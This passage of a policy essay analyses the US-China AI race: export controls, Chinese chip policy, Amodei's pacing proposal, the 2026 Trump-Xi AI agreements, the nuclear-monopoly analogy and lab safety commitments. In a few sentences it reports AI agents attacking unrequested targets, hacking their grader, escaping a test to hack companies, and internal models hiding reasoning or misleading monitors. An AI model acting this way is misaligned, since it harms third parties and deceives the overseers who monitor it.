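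Beijing evidently became more ambitious about technology in general, since its plans also gave more prominence to an industry that the 2022 controls did not target. Ben Murphy, a translator of Chinese policy documents at CSET, points out that commercial spaceflight got one passing mention in the 2021 plan and is one of ten new industries in the 2026 plan. But the two plans differ in tone. Triolo finds the new one more concerned with security and with breaking bottlenecks, as one would expect from a government that had lost access to foreign chips.

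### What the controls did to Chinese chipmaking

US export controls changed the behaviour of Chinese companies more clearly than that of the government. Beijing had wanted domestic chips for years, but AI companies preferred Nvidia's because they were better. Once the companies could no longer count on buying Nvidia's chips, they had their own reason to want domestic ones.

The Chinese government has made it cheaper to switch to domestic chips. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management describes a proposal to treat domestic products as 20 per cent cheaper when officials compare bids. He also cites reports that subsidies halve the electricity bills of some data centres running on Chinese chips. Alibaba's cloud business has shipped hundreds of thousands of AI chips that the company designed. Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei's chips before the 2026 plan was final, because companies now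 need to support domestic hardware to win large government contracts.

China's chip output has not kept up with demand. Anthropic argues that China's earlier investments in chips did not protect its laboratories from the export controls, because Chinese factories still lack the most advanced machines and can't make fast memory in large quantities. Liang broadly agrees about the shortage. He told investors that the factories could not make enough domestic chips and that the software for them was no longer the problem. The Chinese business site Huxiu published a version of the transcript that mentions work to run DeepSeek's models on 16,000 Huawei chips, but it warned that the text came from speech-recognition software and might contain wrong numbers.

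Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees the clearest influence of the controls in policies to waste less computing power. The 2026 plan would connect data centres in a national network and send work to those with idle machines. It would also move companies and government offices onto large cloud services, which they use much less than their American counterparts do. These policies are a direct response to American policy, but they are hard to call a race to superintelligence because they are meant to get more ordinary work out of scarce chips.

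Washington later provided a small test by loosening the controls to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a better chip than anything China could make in quantity. Beijing limited imports to protect its own chipmakers. The simplest explanation is that China wants self-reliance for its own sake and would pursue it whatever the United States did, but a government that had already lost its supply once would also be wary of depending on it again. If that wariness explains the limits, American policy did cause the behaviour, and reversing the policy no longer reverses the effect. Defenders of the controls therefore cannot treat China's response as proof that the controls never mattered, although critics also cannot promise that dropping them would calm China.

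DeepSeek's success in January 2025 strengthened each government's belief in its own policy. The company had trained on H800s, chips that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, compared the two sides' reactions. A committee of the US House of Representatives treated the chips as a loophole that Washington should close. Xinhua said that DeepSeek had shattered the illusion that controls could hold China back, and that sanctions only forced Chinese companies to innovate. Engineers on the Chinese forum Zhihu were less triumphant, noting that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software. Liu and Widder conclude, much as Arbel and Tokson do, that talk of a race helps to create the evidence for it. They studied what people said rather than how governments made decisions, so they show that both sides could easily justify escalating,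 but not that Beijing would have spent less without the American threat.

### One researcher's two reasons

In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, explained in a blog post why he was still racing. The post spread widely in China, and Zhang (2026) translates parts of it in ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make chips run a model efficiently, and he expected AI to write them as well as he could within six months to a year. He carried on because if he stopped, "other companies' models would develop all the same" and end his career anyway. He felt he had no choice but to join what he called a cruel arms race.

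This reason has little to do with American policy. DeepSeek's competitors include Alibaba and Moonshot as well as OpenAI, and Liu Shengyu would have lost his advantage to any of them.

His other reason was that he did not trust the American laboratories Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the best AI cheaply and openly to everyone. He compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, and said this fear was why he had chosen DeepSeek and stayed. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent, but suspects that he saw it as a fair answer to Amodei's accusations against the Chinese system.

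His reasoning is the comparative-risk reply with the sides reversed. Amodei's promise to share did not reassure him, because he expected the company in the lead to keep the best models for a small minority.

Zhang reports that comments on the post were overwhelmingly supportive and that the state-owned news outlet Yicai covered it sympathetically. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked for its removal. In Zhang's account, Chinese engineers had until recently assumed that they shared ideals and business interests with their American counterparts, and were angry to learn that some Americans believed they were fighting a new Cold War. Policy analysts in Beijing had been suspicious all along. They tended to look for a commercial motive or a coordinated plot, and found it hard to believe that Amodei meant what he said.

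The kernel engineer's viral post is better evidence of provocation than most of what politicians say, because he names the American company that influenced him and a decision it affected. But one engineer does not set Chinese policy, and the people who commented on his post are not a fair sample of China's researchers. Anthropic's influence on him also had limits. If the company had been friendlier, he might have felt better about his American rivals, but the others would still have threatened his job.

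### How to tell an independent race from a provoked one

The best test would be a lasting American slowdown. Chinese laboratories would probably slow down at first whatever their motives, because they would have less to follow. What they did in the months after catching up would be more informative. If they went on to train much larger models without an American example, they would be racing largely for their own reasons. If they turned to cheaper products and better robots instead, their earlier push for larger models would probably have been a response to American progress.

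If China's supply of chips suddenly increased, the way the government used them would reveal more about its aims. It would put a large share into one enormous cluster for a favoured laboratory if it were aiming at superintelligence, but would spread the chips among cloud companies, factories and hospitals if it cared mainly about adoption. According to Triolo, the 2026 plan leaves room for both, since it calls for computing power that small firms can afford and also for exploring the building of "ultra-large" clusters.

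The timing of such a cluster would help show whether America had provoked it. If Beijing ordered one within weeks of an American Manhattan Project, it would look like a response, unless provincial officials had already been planning it for two years. The AI+ initiative sets goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035, and officials will have to explain how they mean to meet them. A new, explicit target for AGI would be a much clearer sign that China was racing than another mention of exploring it, especially if provincial leaders' promotions depended on meeting the target.

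Chinese leaders' private statements would be better evidence than their public ones. In public they have reason to tell foreigners that American pressure forced them to race, and to tell their own citizens that China follows its own path. Liang's leaked remarks are valuable because he made them privately to investors. He said that DeepSeek's founders had started out with goodwill towards the world and a wish to do something useful for humanity, which suggests they were racing for their own reasons. But he also wanted to cut China's lag behind American AI to six months and then to three, so he was measuring himself against the Americans too.

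## Does seeking a lead prevent agreement with China?

If American and Chinese companies would keep developing AI whatever the other side did, slowing both would require an agreement between their governments. The arms-control critics doubt that a country can reach one while openly trying to win. Events in the autumn of 2026 provided a rough test of this. Amodei, the best-known supporter of a democratic lead, called for slower development and coordination with China, and over the next ten weeks Trump and Xi met twice and discussed AI both times.

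### Slower models and tighter controls

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He thought this would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying their faults. Two things had since convinced him. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up its own development by helping to build the next models. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program that graded them. He wanted development to continue, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

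His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this at once.
2. Companies in the democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
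3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

In Bauschard's summary, Amodei also argued that the democracies can slow down by themselves only by the size of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because those projects could pull ahead if the democracies slowed by more. To protect that lead, he wanted Washington to refuse to sell China powerful chips or the machines for making them, and to stop Chinese companies from smuggling chips or using them remotely in foreign data centres, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

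He had defended this combination before. When ChinaTalk asked how someone worried about racing could support export controls, he answered that the two "aren't really opposed", because his worry was a race between evenly matched countries. But in September he wrote that global pacing "will require cooperation with China", the country whose access to chips he wanted Washington to restrict. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), raised the question China would obviously ask: "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

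### Beijing's answer

The Chinese government replied two days after the essay appeared. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that all parties should work together on AI, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. The commerce ministry was harsher and called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan remarks that the ministry was treating a chief executive's blog post as though it were White House policy. The mistake was understandable. The week before, the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models, and the day before, Trump had said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

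The state-run Global Times interviewed three Chinese researchers. Telecoms policy commentator Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation but calls for restrictions on its chips, computing power and models, and openly tries to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute argued that once people describe AI as a technology that determines national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". If so, Chinese officials will find it hard to see a safety proposal from Anthropic as anything but a move in a contest between states.

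A state newspaper chose these researchers, so their views are weak evidence of what Chinese scholars think in general. Their claim that cooperation and containment are incompatible is also too strong, because governments often restrict trade with a rival and still make agreements with it. A better argument is that China has less to gain from signing a pacing agreement, because the agreement asks it to slow down while it is behind and the controls make it harder to catch up afterwards.

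Even if this is right, Amodei could reasonably think the controls worth the cost. Suppose the United States can slow down by L months on its own, which is the size of its lead, or by T months if China agrees to slow down too. If the chance of such an agreement is q, the time it can expect for safety work is:

qT + (1 − q)L

Suppose T is 51 months, the delay that a common rule produced in Gan's model, and tighter controls would raise L from 12 months to 24. Without the controls, the United States can expect 12 + 39q months. With them, it gets at least 24, even if they destroy any hope of agreement. The controls are therefore the better choice if q, the chance of a deal without them, is below about 31 per cent. Above that, the choice depends on how much the controls would reduce the chance of a deal. This calculation favours the controls, because it counts a month in which only Americans slow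 down as equal to a month in which everybody does. It also assumes that the leader would spend its lead on safety.

### What the two governments agreed

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh among the official results. The two governments agreed to set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. Their armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

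The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes the dialogue and the channel in nearly the same words, apart from the term "super intelligence", so both governments have confirmed them. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs.

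Some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it. Nearly two months later, public statements still left out who would staff it and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

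In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. The plan included no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

On 16 November the Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Amodei had asked for limits of this kind. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC afterwards that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". He also said that day that he would not allow strong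 regulations to control AI.

Bessent described a more specific agreement to CNBC on 20 November, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions. In it, Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control.

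| Result | American source | Chinese source | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue (September) | White House fact sheet | Official list of results | What the talks could decide |
| Incident channel (September) | White House fact sheet | Official list of results | Which incidents count, who answers, what follows |
| "Minimum guardrails" (November) | Trump, in an interview | None in the official account | What the guardrails are |
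| Humans in military decisions (November) | Bessent, in an interview | Only a general remark by Xi about human control | How either side would carry it out or check |

Neither government appears to have published a binding text on AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by 28 November neither had explained how the military pledge would work. Both governments had said the next exchange in the dialogue would take place by the end of November, but Xinhua's account of Shenzhen does not mention one.

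### Did pressure keep the agreements shallow?

The order of events suggests that pressure does not make talks impossible. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), called it unrealistic to expect China at the negotiating table after Amodei had labelled the country a "grave danger". The letter appeared on 24 September, while Xi was in Washington, and two days later both governments announced the dialogue. In November, Xi received Trump three days after new chip restrictions and still called for closer coordination on AI safety.

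The Biden administration had a similar experience. It tightened its chip controls in October 2023, and a month later Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. That November the two presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and about two weeks later Washington tightened the controls again. Talks and restrictions have therefore coexisted for three years. But officials held no second round of the Geneva talks before Biden left office, so the talks achieved little.

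A critic can fairly answer that only undemanding agreements have survived. Nothing the two countries agreed to in 2026 requires either of them to give up chips or models, or to delay their development. They promised to talk, to warn each other and to keep people involved in decisions that most generals would want to make themselves anyway. Chip controls may be one reason they went no further. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the big disputes the summit left unsettled.

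If the controls were the main obstacle, however, Beijing might have offered stricter commitments in return for chips. Xinhua's accounts of the two summits contain no such offer, although a government would probably make one in private. Beijing may also not want the available chips enough to make stricter commitments for them. Bessent noted that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they could buy under licence.

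The clearest evidence that seeking a lead limits agreement concerns Washington. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he again opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Chinese researchers had argued that the pursuit of a lead would put China off, but in public, at least, it was the United States, the country in the lead, that resisted constraints.

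This fits the critics' theory, but it has other explanations. Trump dislikes most regulation of AI and might have refused limits even if China had no AI industry. Xi risks little by calling for coordination, since slower progress at the frontier would give Chinese laboratories time to catch up. Neither president has shown that he would accept inspectors in his country's data centres, and without that or a similar check, an agreement to slow down would depend on trust that neither side has.

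### Salib's bargain

The law professor Peter Salib takes a position between Amodei and the Chinese critics. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) argue that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle China, presumably by holding back its AI development, and use that threat to get a deal that binds both countries. The subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", suggests that Washington would drop the threat once Beijing agreed. Most critics of the race would instead conclude from China's position that Washington should ease the pressure.

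In such a bargain, pressure helps produce agreement only if the United States is willing to lift it. Amodei wants to keep the restrictions because he thinks a Chinese lead would be dangerous in itself, and a promise from Beijing to go slower would not address that concern. Aschenbrenner expects China to accept an American victory and a share of the benefits once it has no better option. If Salib and Goldstein are right, Beijing would refuse those terms.

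Whether a deal leaves China permanently second depends on what the deal limits. Suppose American laboratories are 18 months ahead, the upper end of Liang Wenfeng's estimate. If both countries agree to halve their speed, after two years each has made a year's ordinary progress and China is as far behind as before. If they agree instead that nobody may go beyond a certain level of capability until tests show it is safe, and the Americans have already reached that level, the Chinese can continue until they reach it too and the gap disappears. Beijing therefore has good reason to prefer a ceiling. Amodei wants pacing that does not sacrifice the American lead, which such a ceiling would eliminate.

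For a threat to work, Beijing must also believe that it will suffer if it refuses and get relief if it accepts, and Washington has given it less reason to expect the relief. American officials tightened the controls in the week of the Shenzhen summit and did not publicly offer to lift them in exchange for anything. Pressure might also provoke the kind of attack Katzke and Futerman fear. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead might look to China like "a closing window". He cites FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy*, which wrote in a 2025 report that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed American companies were close to AGI. A threat to hold back China's progress would make the window seem to be closing faster.

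### Ten weeks of diplomacy

Two summits cannot show how seeking a lead affects agreements, because nobody knows what Xi would have accepted if the Commerce Department had not changed the controls. Trump and Xi were also bargaining over tariffs, rare earths, Iran and Taiwan. They may have agreed on an AI dialogue because it was easy to announce, and either president might have wanted a calm meeting for reasons unrelated to AI. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw the working-level talks and crisis mechanisms as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". It will take years to judge whether that attempt succeeds.

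The Cold War suggests that a limited first agreement can lead to better ones, sometimes quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. COCOM, the West's system of export controls, stayed in force throughout. Limits on long-range missiles came only in 1972, after the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in the number it had on land. The Soviet Union had accepted the test ban while it was behind, so being behind did not rule out every agreement. But it agreed to stop building missiles only after it had caught up, much as Salib and Goldstein would expect.

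Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariff cuts and the trade truce still to settle. The first real warning sent through the incident channel would be better evidence about cooperation on AI than another summit, because a government that warns its rival about a dangerous model also reveals something about what the model can do.

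## Have leaders used a lead to be careful?

Amodei and Aschenbrenner both imagined democracies using about six months of their lead for safety work. Critics expect whoever is ahead to use the time to get further ahead. The United States has held such a lead at least twice. It was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it has led in AI since at least 2023.

### The atomic monopoly

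The United States had 2 atomic bombs at the end of 1945, 9 a year later, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, according to figures its government later declassified. The arsenal grew slowly at first mainly because many scientists had left the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos and the reactors that made plutonium were wearing out; restraint had little to do with it. In the spring of 1948 the laboratory tested designs that got more bombs out of the same material. The arsenal then began to grow quickly, more than a year before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

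The people who made the plutonium became more careful after the war. In 1945 operators at the Hanford site dissolved reactor fuel soon after removing it, which released large amounts of radioactive iodine over eastern Washington. They later let the fuel cool longer, so most of the iodine decayed before they dissolved it, and the releases fell steeply. But in December 1949, ten weeks after President Truman announced the Soviet test, they processed barely cooled fuel in a secret experiment meant to help detect Soviet plutonium plants.

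The clearest decision about how to use the lead was whether to build the hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. In October 1949 a committee of scientists chaired by Robert Oppenheimer advised the Atomic Energy Commission not to rush to build it. Most of them argued that American restraint might set an example. They thought the United States was far enough ahead to be careful, because its stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with even if the Soviet Union built the new weapon. Truman heard the final recommendation on 31 January 1950, in a meeting of about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, his advisers said yes, and he ordered the work to go on.

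The physicist Herbert York, a former head of one of the American weapons laboratories, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have waited to develop the hydrogen bomb. It tested its first full hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later. Andrei Sakharov, who worked on the Soviet bomb, thought Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. York and Sakharov could both be right, since waiting might have put the United States at little risk and still not have stopped the Soviet programme.

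This history fits the critics' expectation, but the comparison with AI is loose. Truman's officials feared the Soviet Union and did not expect their own bombs to act against them. A leader who fears the technology itself has more reason to hold back. The government also owned every bomb, so it faced no pressure from American competitors. And Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb when his lead was shrinking, while defenders of an AI lead hope for a wide and lasting one.

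American officials had also misjudged how long their lead would last. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953, which was about four years too late. A government cannot plan how to use a lead if it is that wrong about when the lead will end.

### How far ahead American AI is

The lead in AI is easier to estimate because anyone can test a published model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index of ability. On this index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American.

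In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing centre, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had yet evaluated. CAISI uses a method from school examinations that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek's model, which means its odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as good. The gap varied by task. DeepSeek's model scored 97 per cent on a mathematics competition, against 100 for GPT-5.5, but only 44 per cent against 78 on rewriting software in another programming language.

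Other estimates come from Stanford University's AI Index, as reported by Caixin Global (2026), and from Britain's AI Security Institute, as reported by The Decoder.

| Who measured | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, April 2026 | About 8 months |
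| Stanford | Scores of the top American and Chinese models, 2026 report | 2.7 per cent |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models from any country, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AI Security Institute | Open and leading closed models, 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in early 2025 |

Stanford's figure looks much smaller than the others, but a small difference in scores can still represent months of work. The size of the gap also depends on the tests used. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, its model looked only two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that nobody outside could have trained on. CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the answer, but Epoch AI's average is close to CAISI's figure. The last two rows of the table are only a rough guide to China's position, since they compare open models with closed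 ones. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quotes Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who called the gap between the two countries "narrow and fragile".

All these tests, except perhaps some of Britain's, rely on models that outsiders can use, so they miss unreleased ones. If American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, the tests understate the American lead. A fair estimate for 2026 is a lead of four to eight months between released models, and possibly more if unreleased models are counted. That is well short of the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for, and a six-month pause could use up most of the lead.

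### Promises and releases

OpenAI once used a lead roughly as defenders of the strategy imagine. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient. This comparison is better evidence than one between American and Chinese laboratories because it follows a single laboratory as the pressure on it rose. But both American and Chinese rivals had gained on OpenAI, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

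Anthropic had gone further, promising in its 2023 safety policy to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026 it replaced that promise with a set of plans it would carry out regardless of what others did, and a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry. One executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

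Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the strictest protections might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) added that if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company admitted that this had "not yet arisen".

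An appendix to the same policy contains a promise close to the defenders' theory. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. "Highly capable" here means able to fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic would have to be ahead of OpenAI and Google as well as DeepSeek, so the promise could remain untested even if the United States were far ahead of China.

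The laboratories delayed some releases in 2026. After announcing Mythos in April, Anthropic waited about two months before offering the public a version with more safeguards. In July Altman said OpenAI had been forced to pause training after its agents escaped from a test and hacked two companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). On 1 September it said it would soon release Astra widely, with the most dangerous abilities limited at first to trusted testers.

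These delays lasted from a few weeks to about two months, so the companies used part of the American lead to be careful. They said they delayed because of what their models could do or had done. A company with no lead might have been just as alarmed, though it might also have felt less able to wait.

Holding back a release does not necessarily slow the race. In August Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that it had no plans to sell. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff were using it "heavily" for coding and for generating data. Keeping a model inside the company stops outside hackers from using it, but the company can still use it to build the next one. Outsiders could have trouble telling whether a laboratory was being careful or quietly extending its lead.

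### The employees' letter and the autumn

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI that automates its own development. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and pointed out that the signatories wanted the means to slow down later, not a slowdown now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives. Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording.

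The signatories gave the same reason for not acting alone that Anthropic had given in February, but applied it to countries as well. They wrote that "each company—and country" was under intense pressure not to slow down by itself. They had worked under an American lead for more than three years and did not think it gave any one of their employers room to stop.

Altman and Musk echoed Amodei's call in September for slower development. Leicht and Singer (2026) noted in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that the industry had yet to agree on what a slower pace meant. It could mean a limit on what models can do, computing power, or the share of resources that goes into building new systems. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst whom Qi interviewed, predicted that no company would really slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running".

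Two months later the evidence was mixed. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who said both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released and had found them difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

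OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Both companies had accepted some delay, so Ma was too cynical. But they also kept building models that, according to their own employees, they did not know how to control. One would expect a leader that meant to use its lead for safety to stop, or nearly stop, at that point. According to Mills, employees feared that executives would choose profit instead.

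### China as an argument against rules

American officials regularly cite China when they oppose AI regulation. Opening a Senate hearing on 8 May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to innovate faster, without European-style rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, arguing that the United States was in a race with its adversaries. On 15 September 2026, three days after the executives' call for a slowdown, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would cost America its competitive edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that week that laboratories should be accountable for what they create, but that it was important to stay ahead.

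Other officials have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. In a speech on 24 October 2024, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, argued that safety rules would help America compete, because soldiers and officials are slow to adopt systems they don't trust. Supporters of a proposed ban on state AI laws also warned about Chinese competition, but senators voted 99 to 1 to drop the ban in July 2025.

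Leicht and Singer think that Beijing rejected the September proposal partly because it feared American containment, and that it may change its mind if Chinese companies find similar dangers in their own models.

Anthropic expects a wide lead to free Washington to regulate, but Johnson and Cruz spoke while America was ahead and treated rules as a threat to that lead. A defender of Anthropic's view can answer that seven or eight months is not a wide lead, and that politicians might be more willing to regulate with a lead of two years. That is possible, but Johnson did not say how large a lead would make him accept a moratorium.

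### Rivalry at home

In 1950 Truman could decide by himself what to do with the American lead in nuclear weapons, but the American lead in AI belongs to several competing companies. Between 13 November and 11 December 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released four models that Epoch AI scored between 149.9 and 154, with overlapping margins of error. Chinese models released that autumn by Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek scored about 145. An American company that paused for six months would have lost its place to another American company well before a Chinese one caught up.

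A wider national lead would not change this, and the companies also have investors to satisfy. In early September OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, in what could be record offerings, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic updated its models that week partly because customers had complained that one was too expensive and refused too many legitimate requests.

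Competition between American companies can also undo one company's refusal, even when China plays no part. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused the Defense Department's terms for military use of its models, and the department labelled it a supply chain risk. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks, as Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports.

The two kinds of pressure are hard to separate in what people in the industry say. According to Fortune (2026), a researcher who resigned from Anthropic said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Those competitors could be Chinese labs or other American ones. The difference matters because export controls can slow Chinese labs such as DeepSeek but not American ones such as OpenAI.

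Rivalry between states makes rivalry between companies harder to solve. An American law could require every American laboratory to slow down together, and a lead over China would give them time to do so. But fear of China is one of the main arguments against such a law, and Anthropic named the lack of federal action as a reason for weakening its promise. The companies could try to agree among themselves, but Leicht warns that almost as much risk would remain if even one major developer refused, and that the president might be able to use antitrust law to block the agreement.

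## Can a leading state prove that it will share?

During a race, outsiders can watch whether the leading country is being careful. Its promise to share is harder to check, because it only has to keep that promise after winning, when other countries can do little if it changes its mind. They have to judge beforehand whether the promise is sincere.

### Why intentions are hard to read

In the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), the political scientist Sebastian Rosato argues that great powers can never be confident that others have peaceful intentions. Even in an open democracy, a handful of people plan how to use force against major rivals, and they can keep those plans secret or lie about them. The plans can also change when new leaders take over or the balance of power shifts. Governments also have reasons to mislead, since one that plans aggression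 wants to look peaceful so that its victims relax, while a peaceful one may want to look aggressive to deter attack.

A promise to share does not prove that a leading coalition will share. A coalition that meant to exploit its lead would make the same promise, because doing so would win supporters and calm rivals while requiring almost nothing of it. Amodei's sincerity would not prove it either, since he runs a company and future American governments would decide what to do with the lead.

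Rosato also rejects the usual clues to a state's intentions. He thinks membership of international institutions shows little, because nobody can force a powerful state to obey their rules. Past behaviour is a good guide only if the same leader has the same goals in the same circumstances. A country with a decisive advantage in AI would be in unprecedented circumstances, so America's treatment of its allies after 1945 is weaker evidence than it looks.

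### What makes a signal costly

*Correspondence* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015), published in the journal *International Security*, replies to Rosato. Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd hold that states can reveal their intentions through costly signals. A costly signal is an act that would be much worse for a state with bad intentions than for one with good intentions, so a well-meaning state is more likely to do it. A military parade is expensive but doesn't reveal intentions, because it costs peaceful and aggressive governments the same.

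An official in Jakarta might think there is a 30 per cent chance that the leading state will share. Out of 100 possible leading states, 30 would share and 70 would exploit their lead. All 100 would promise to share, because they lose nothing by promising, so hearing the promise leaves the official's estimate at 30 per cent.

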